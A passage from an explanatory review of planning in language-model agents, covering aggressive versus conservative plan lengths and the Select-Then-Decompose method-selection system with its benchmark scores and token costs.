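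The 40% saving is probably close to a best case. The statistics were perfectly accurate because the researchers calculated them from the test problems, and only the aggressive agent received them. When the models translated the layout into PDDL, they often recorded likely connections as certain, so wrong statistics would probably cause many failures, though the researchers did not test this.

A hybrid agent started aggressively and became conservative after a set number of failures. When it wrote its own actions, it made fewer failed attempts than the aggressive agent and used nearly as few calls. The researchers recommend long plans when the agent has reliable prior knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a familiar website. For a laboratory procedure, where a mistake could ruin the work, they recommend accepting the extra calls that shorter plans require. The advice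 is reasonable, but they have tested it only in simple text games.

### Choosing an arrangement for each task

An agent can also choose a planning method before it starts a task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using GPT-4o mini without tools. The table shows scores for four of the paper's tests. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and the writing test requires a story that includes the answers to ten trivia questions.

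| Test | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Plan as a list | Plan as a dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.8 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.6 | 86.2 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Trivia writing | 51.4 | 51.3 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| HotpotQA | 60.3 | 63.2 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

No method was best on every test. ReAct did best on programming but worst on HotpotQA, where it had no search engine and so received no new information between steps.

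In Liu and colleagues' system, a model reads the task, picks a method, uses it, and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, starting with the one that takes the least compute, and can switch up to three times. About 85% of the time, it settled on a method that needs only one model call. On HumanEval and HotpotQA, the system came close to the best scores while using 24.77% of the average number of tokens.

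Most of the benefit seems to be in using fewer tokens. On HumanEval, the full system scored 88.6% with an average of 846 tokens. Starting from a random method, it scored 87.2% with 2,782 tokens, and always trying a direct answer first, it scored 86.6% with only 542. HumanEval has 164 problems, so these accuracy gaps amount to two or three problems. Always using ReAct scored slightly higher than the full system, so a developer who already knows which method suits one kind of task may not need a model to choose.

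In 2026, Oota and colleagues extended the idea to agents that act in an environment. They use routine plans for familiar tasks, step-by-step planning for structured but unfamiliar tasks, and subgoals for tasks with several stages. They examine the choice of method separately from whether the agent keeps to it, because a good choice helps little if the agent then falls back to deciding one step at a time.
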